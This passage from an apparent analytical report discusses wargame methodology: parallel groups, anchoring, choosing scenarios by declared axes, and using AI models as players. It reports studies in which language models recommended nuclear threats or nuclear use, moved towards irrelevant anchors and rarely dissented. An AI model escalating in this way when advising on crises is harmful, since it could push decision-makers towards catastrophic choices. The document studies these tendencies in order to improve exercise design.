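**Parallel groups** show whether a conclusion depends on who played. Nagle prefers small games because organisers can easily reset them and players take more risks. He suggests that institutions pay for a series on a topic instead of a single event. But 288 people playing for two hours use 576 working hours. Few governments could spare that many senior officials, so most players would be deputies or outsiders, who may behave differently from ministers. Any mistake in the script would also affect every group.

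Nagle recommends changing the starting conditions between games to deal with shared mistakes, but says to manage the changes closely "to avoid contradictory results". That caution seems misplaced when the changes are deliberate. If players favour escalation only when the story begins with a Chinese breakthrough, that contradiction between games is the most useful result of the series.

Nagle argues that playing a game in stages doesn't necessarily entrench early conclusions. He thinks the first framing has more power when a decision is made in a single stage, and that returning to an issue lets people bring in new information and improve their proposals. He bases this on research into executive decisions, not on experiments with war games. Anderson's participants still leaned towards their first explanation after writing the opposite one, so revisiting an issue probably weakens a first impression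 without removing it. The two-turn test would measure this as a fall in the index between turns that doesn't reach zero.

None of these procedures prevents selective use of the results. Downes-Martin's interview with the sponsor could help if the director also asked what result would change the sponsor's mind. Writing down the answer before play and attaching it to the final report would make it harder to fault the method only after an unwelcome result. The sponsor could still act differently, and may have good reasons to.

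### Choosing scenarios across declared axes

The choice of scenarios can mislead a government even if each game is run fairly. In the mid-2000s, the US federal government used the National Planning Scenarios, a set of 15 disasters, to help decide which emergency capabilities the country needed. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat. An official could have assessed each scenario without bias and still concluded that the country mainly needed defences against terrorists.

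For AI, they propose choosing scenarios by a published rule. They take four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI used in biology, and AI used in cyberattacks. For each class they declare three axes with two values each, which gives eight combinations, and look for a scenario to fit each one. For cyberattacks, the axes are whether someone intended the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts alone or a person approves its actions.

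The method would have exposed a gap in the Army's April 2026 exercise, which involved a deliberate enemy attack. Filling in the other half of the intent axis would have required a case in which nobody intended harm.

Mengesha and colleagues then ask what capabilities a government would need in each scenario. They define a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI model that is already in use. Raters decide whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and harmful side effects on three-point scales. Officials can then apply different rules to the same ratings. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least partly without severe side effects, while a stricter rule counts only those in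 which it changes the course of the crisis.

In the pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice. The abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries came near the top under most rules. But under the strict rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use rose to first place with 32%. They treat the rankings as tentative and present the pilot as an illustration of the method.

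They also acknowledge its limits. Expert time is the main obstacle, since rating all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments from each complete set of raters. The ratings are informed guesses wherever governments have never acted. Another team would choose different axes, and no scenario can reveal a danger that lies outside the chosen axes. Giving every scenario equal weight doesn't remove the problem, because the choice of scenarios then determines the weights.

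Another source of bias is the rule of choosing the more severe scenario when more than one fits the same combination. This may be sensible for emergency planning, but it biases the whole library towards disasters. The scenarios also fit a future of rapid AI progress better than a slow one. Since every scenario is about AI, the library can't show whether a government should spend its next million on AI or on floods. Twelve of the 15 American scenarios favoured one threat, and all of the scenarios here do, although the researchers state this focus in the title.

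Declaring the axes lets outsiders see and dispute these choices. A critic could add an axis, such as whether the first official explanation turns out to be wrong, and see whether the list of capabilities changes. This is much harder when a sponsor has picked one frightening story. However, declaring the axes does nothing to stop players from anchoring on whatever they hear first within a scenario.

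### AI models as players

Human groups are expensive, so organisers might ask AI models to play the many variants that people have no time for. League and Dawson (2026) note in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that models can play hundreds of games in hours. Organisers could change one sentence of a briefing, rerun the game, and see whether the recommendations change.

Language models are also prone to anchoring. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) asked four small models 100 factual questions with numerical answers. Before some questions, they added an irrelevant sentence that mentioned a slot machine and a low or high number. All four models' answers moved towards that number. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reports mostly similar effects in six open-source models, with large differences between models. Neither study tested the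 most capable models, which may be less affected by irrelevant numbers.

Larger models are also sensitive to how a crisis is presented. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. To some crisis questions, they added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was possible. When the text mentioned such a strike, three models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use significantly more often, by about 4 to 8 percentage points. The choice of country made a larger difference. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect the two countries' real policies.

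In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play 21 games against one another in a different set of nuclear crises. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but a third when there was one. GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning three-quarters. Each model played only 12 games against the other models, and the crises differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole reversal.

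League and Dawson found that an explicit goal may also matter. Their AI players avoided war over a disputed border, even after Red received extra nuclear weapons. When the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the escalation comes from the models or from the design of the game.

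This sensitivity could help organisers check a script. If one added sentence changes what several models recommend, the organisers should test whether it also changes what people recommend. They would need to run each version many times, because a model often gives different answers to the same question. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, all five attempts agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions.

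Repeating a game with the same model can't remove a bias that is present in every run. If the correlation between answers from a thousand runs were 0.3, they would provide little more information than answers from three independent players, however precise the average looked. Jensen and colleagues had a related problem, with 380,560 answers but only 151 scenarios, so they used the scenario rather than the single answer as the unit of analysis. Using several models from different developers would help, though models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

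It is also doubtful that models change their minds as people do. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with students who had played the same geopolitical simulations. Depending on the model, the chosen action matched the students' in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round, and in 16% to 33% in the second. With agreement this low, the models are a poor guide to what human players will do in the second turn, when the anchoring test takes its most important measurement. The fall in agreement isn't necessarily a fault in the models, because two groups of students might also have disagreed more as the story developed.

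Models may also be poor at dissent. When Lamparth and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play whole teams, the simulated players rarely disagreed, even when told to. Making all the players pacifists or aggressive sociopaths had no significant effect on the results. Those models are now very old, and newer ones may argue better, but organisers should check this before using a simulated team to look for groupthink.

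A model may even repeat history regardless of what happens in the game. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation. This is a problem for anyone who wants to replay Midway or the SIGMA games with AI players, because their training data probably includes how both turned out.

For now, the safest time to use models is before the human game. Several models could play the two-turn incident with the reports in both orders, different wording and different culprits. The organisers could then give human groups the variants that most changed the models' play. They should also include a few that made no difference to the models, so that they can detect wording that sways only officials.
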